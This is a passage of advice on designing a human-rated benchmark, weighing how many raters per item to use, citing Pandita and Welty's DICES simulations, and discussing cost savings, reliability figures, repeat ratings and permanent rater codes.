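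The plan's 20 ratings per item may still be too few to separate two similar models, since Pandita and Welty's clearest results for DICES came with 40 or 100. A builder whose main aim is to compare models should run a simulation like theirs on pilot ratings, using the measure the benchmark will use.

If the budget is too small even for the basic plan, using 10 raters instead of 20 would halve the total pay for raters and lower the reliability only from 0.94 to 0.88. Dropping the repeats would save less than 7% of the raters' time, and the builder could no longer tell lasting views from slips. Keeping a permanent code for each rater costs almost nothing.
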